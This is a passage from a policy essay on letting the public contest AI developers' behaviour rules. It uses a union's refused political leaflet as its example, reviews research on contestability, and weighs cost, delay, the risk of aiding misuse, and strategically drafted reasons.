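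OpenAI could distinguish the cases by arguing that an election result binds everybody, while a smoker chooses for himself. The union could answer that smoking also harms other people. Under OpenAI's actual explanation, the union can still point out that the two rules look inconsistent, but OpenAI can reply that politics is different without saying how. That reply is hard to attack. It is also a little odd, because OpenAI's explanation treats political speech as especially valuable.

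OpenAI wants its rules to be fully consistent, so an inconsistency would be a defect by its own standard. It explains how to resolve some conflicts. For example, the model should be warm and polite but should not tell white lies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) links differences in models' behavior to problems in their specifications. Requests that models handle differently may therefore reveal conflicts that the developer missed.

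The union could win all three arguments and still not get its leaflet, because OpenAI could adopt the rule again for a new reason, as the SEC did with its order.

### Comparison with scholarship on contestable AI

Most research on contesting AI concerns decisions about individuals, such as a refused loan, so it covers challenges to a model's conduct better than challenges to its rules. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, as people in the EU already do. They describe four designs for such a right, which differ in whether lawmakers fix details such as deadlines in advance or leave them to others, and in whether the law provides only a procedure or also specific grounds on which a challenge can succeed.

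The specimen combines a detailed procedure with three such grounds. OpenAI's existing feedback form offers neither.

An individual right is poorly suited to challenging a general rule that burdens each person only slightly. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several kinds of group right to contest AI systems. Such rights would suit the union, and would have suited the fish smokers' trade association.

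Some affected people, such as the victims of a fraud that Claude notices, may never use the model. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a proposal by Lyons and colleagues that organizations specify who may contest a decision and what they may contest. The specimen lets anyone object. The same article reports an argument by the legal scholar Marco Almada that people should be able to contest design choices at each stage of development. This argument supports inviting comments before a rule takes effect.

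Other scholars ask what information actually helps someone overturn a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show that standard explanations, including counterfactual ones, can reveal that a model makes a mistake somewhere near a person's case but usually not that her own result was wrong. They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal:

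- equally well-supported models disagree about her;
- the decision-maker used false information about her;
- it overlooked other information that would have changed the result.

These apply fairly easily to the leaflet. Two equally good readings of the rule might give opposite answers, the model might have mistaken the union for a party's campaign office, or it might have ignored a note that the leaflet was going to every household. But Freiesleben and colleagues judge decisions by the decision-maker's own principles and deliberately set aside disputes about those principles. The kinds of evidence they describe can therefore show that OpenAI's model misapplied the rule, but not that OpenAI should have chosen a different one.

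Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, similarly distinguish "contestability", which concerns challenges to individual decisions, from "justification", which concerns whether anyone should be using the system at all. They think a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself, while developers have to show that the system is reliable. Experts would check this, and the public would receive assurance that they had done so properly.

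This division of labor is realistic for the data behind a rule, since few nurses will reanalyze a persuasion trial. But the public should not have to rely only on experts the developer chooses. The fish smokers were not microbiologists, yet they knew what high temperatures did to whitefish. It would be better for the developer to publish a short statement for everyone and attach the full evidence, so that the union can hire its own statistician to check it. Abiri also recommends this kind of layering.

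Huang and Grote also propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on a model. Such tests, like the union's reworded requests to ChatGPT, can't show whether tailored leaflets are dangerous.

Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) offers a more practical check on the list. A challenge can fail because people get no explanation, get an explanation but no evidence, have nowhere to take the evidence, face a reviewer who applies no clear standard, or win without anything changing. The eleven items cover the first four problems. Pierson's unchanged term and the SEC's second order show that the fifth also happens, so the specimen also commits the board to act when the panel upholds an objection.

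Stewart studied 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Of the resolved cases, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had at least partial access to evidence, but in only 1 of the 11 where they had none. This is only weak evidence that access causes success, because Stewart coded all the cases alone and warns that strong cases may be more likely both to get access and to succeed. The coding may add to this problem because, in borderline cases, it counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, which is easier for people with strong cases.

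In six other platform disputes among the 109, challengers had full access but still lost because American law shields platforms from liability. Someone with excellent evidence against an AI behavior rule might also lose, since usually no law requires the developer to have a good rule. The review panel in the specimen fills this gap only as long as OpenAI chooses to respect it.

Abiri's proposals come closest to the full list. They include versioned rules, advance notice of important changes, explanations of trade-offs, petitions that the rule-maker must answer, and access to the record for reviewers. Abiri also wants a public register of challenges and the resulting changes. The register would be a useful addition because the union could see whether someone had already raised its objection and how OpenAI had replied.

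But Abiri wants the public to help write the most important rules because the aim is legitimacy, meaning people's belief that those in power have a right to it. People can accept a rule without being able to find its mistakes. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone made policies, even online censorship, seem more legitimate to people in China. A developer might therefore win trust with well-organized documents that contain no evidence anyone could dispute. The eleven items have the narrower purpose of making errors easier to find and correct.

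### Cost and delay

OpenAI's compliance test covered 225 clauses of the Model Spec. A 250-word statement for each would total 56,250 words, and gathering the evidence would take much longer than writing it up. Most of that effort would be wasted on rules about matters such as tone.

Abiri suggests reserving the strictest requirements for systems that substantially affect speech, access to opportunities, or legal outcomes. A developer could similarly write full statements of reasons only for rules that users cannot override and other rules with serious consequences, and explain each of the rest in a sentence. At 250 words each, thirty full statements would come to 7,500 words.

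Developers could probably bear a delay of a few weeks for comments on an important change. Delay is a greater worry for an industry that changes so quickly, but OpenAI lists only four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. Emergencies need an exception. If people discover a way to get weapon instructions from a model, the developer should block it immediately and explain the new rule afterwards.

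A popular product may also attract thousands of objections, some from organized campaigns. The panel could answer each distinct argument once, in public, instead of writing to every person who makes it. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that in government, a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. A company has less to gain from finding errors that mostly harm outsiders, so it may invest too little in looking for them.

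### Helping people misuse the model

If a developer discloses its reasons for a rule against helping with biological weapons, an attacker could learn which questions the developer considers most dangerous. Disclosing test results could be worse, because they might reveal which requests get past the safeguards.

A developer can apply the distinction between grounds and evidence in *ZZ*. It can usually explain that it refuses certain laboratory questions because the answers would help someone make a pathogen more infectious. It can withhold the exact questions, the successful attacks and, if necessary, the failure rate for each topic. The independent reviewer would see all of this material and report whether it supports the rule.

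Like the special advocates in terrorism cases, a reviewer can miss things that affected people would notice. The problem is smaller for a general rule, because a vaccine researcher who has not seen the dangerous questions can still describe the legitimate work the model refuses to help with. But she cannot judge whether a narrower rule would be safe, and the reviewer may not know enough about her field to suggest one.

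Secrecy is harder to justify for the political rule. Campaigns can learn roughly what the model permits by trying different requests, and the data from a persuasion trial would add little to published research. OpenAI might still have good reason to hide its methods for detecting fake accounts. A developer should have to justify secrecy for each piece of information, since a general claim that transparency helps bad actors could be used to justify withholding almost anything.

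### Reasons drafted to resist challenge

A company that expects criticism will have its lawyers write the reasons. They may make vague claims instead of testable ones, or list many grounds, all of which a critic would have to defeat. The EU's sanctions rules created this second problem by allowing one good allegation to support an asset freeze. Abiri also warns that organizations can win deference with policies and review boards that change little in practice, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman calls *legal endogeneity*.

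A developer could reduce these problems by stating which claims its rule depends on and what finding would make it change the rule. In the specimen, OpenAI might promise to reconsider if tailoring added less than one point to a message's effect. If it set an impossible threshold or refused to set one, the union would learn that more research was pointless and could argue directly about whether the rule justified the burden it placed on small organizations.

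Insincere reasons are harder to detect. Challengers needed thousands of internal documents to show that the official reason for the census question was contrived, and most critics of an AI rule will never see such material. The developer should therefore keep a dated record of its discussions and let the independent reviewer compare it with the published reasons. A company could still keep its real motive out of the record, and Abiri notes that even Meta's Oversight Board has suffered from depending on Meta for data.

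*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* raises a different concern, that the more thorough a document like Claude's constitution is, the more it seems to settle questions the public should still be debating. Adding evidence and replies to objections could make this worse, because a polished case for one answer can make the question look closed. Listing the rejected alternatives and the people who lose from a rule helps somewhat, since it shows readers that the developer could have chosen differently. But the developer still decides which alternatives to list and may state objections less strongly than its critics would, so it could let critics write the objections themselves.
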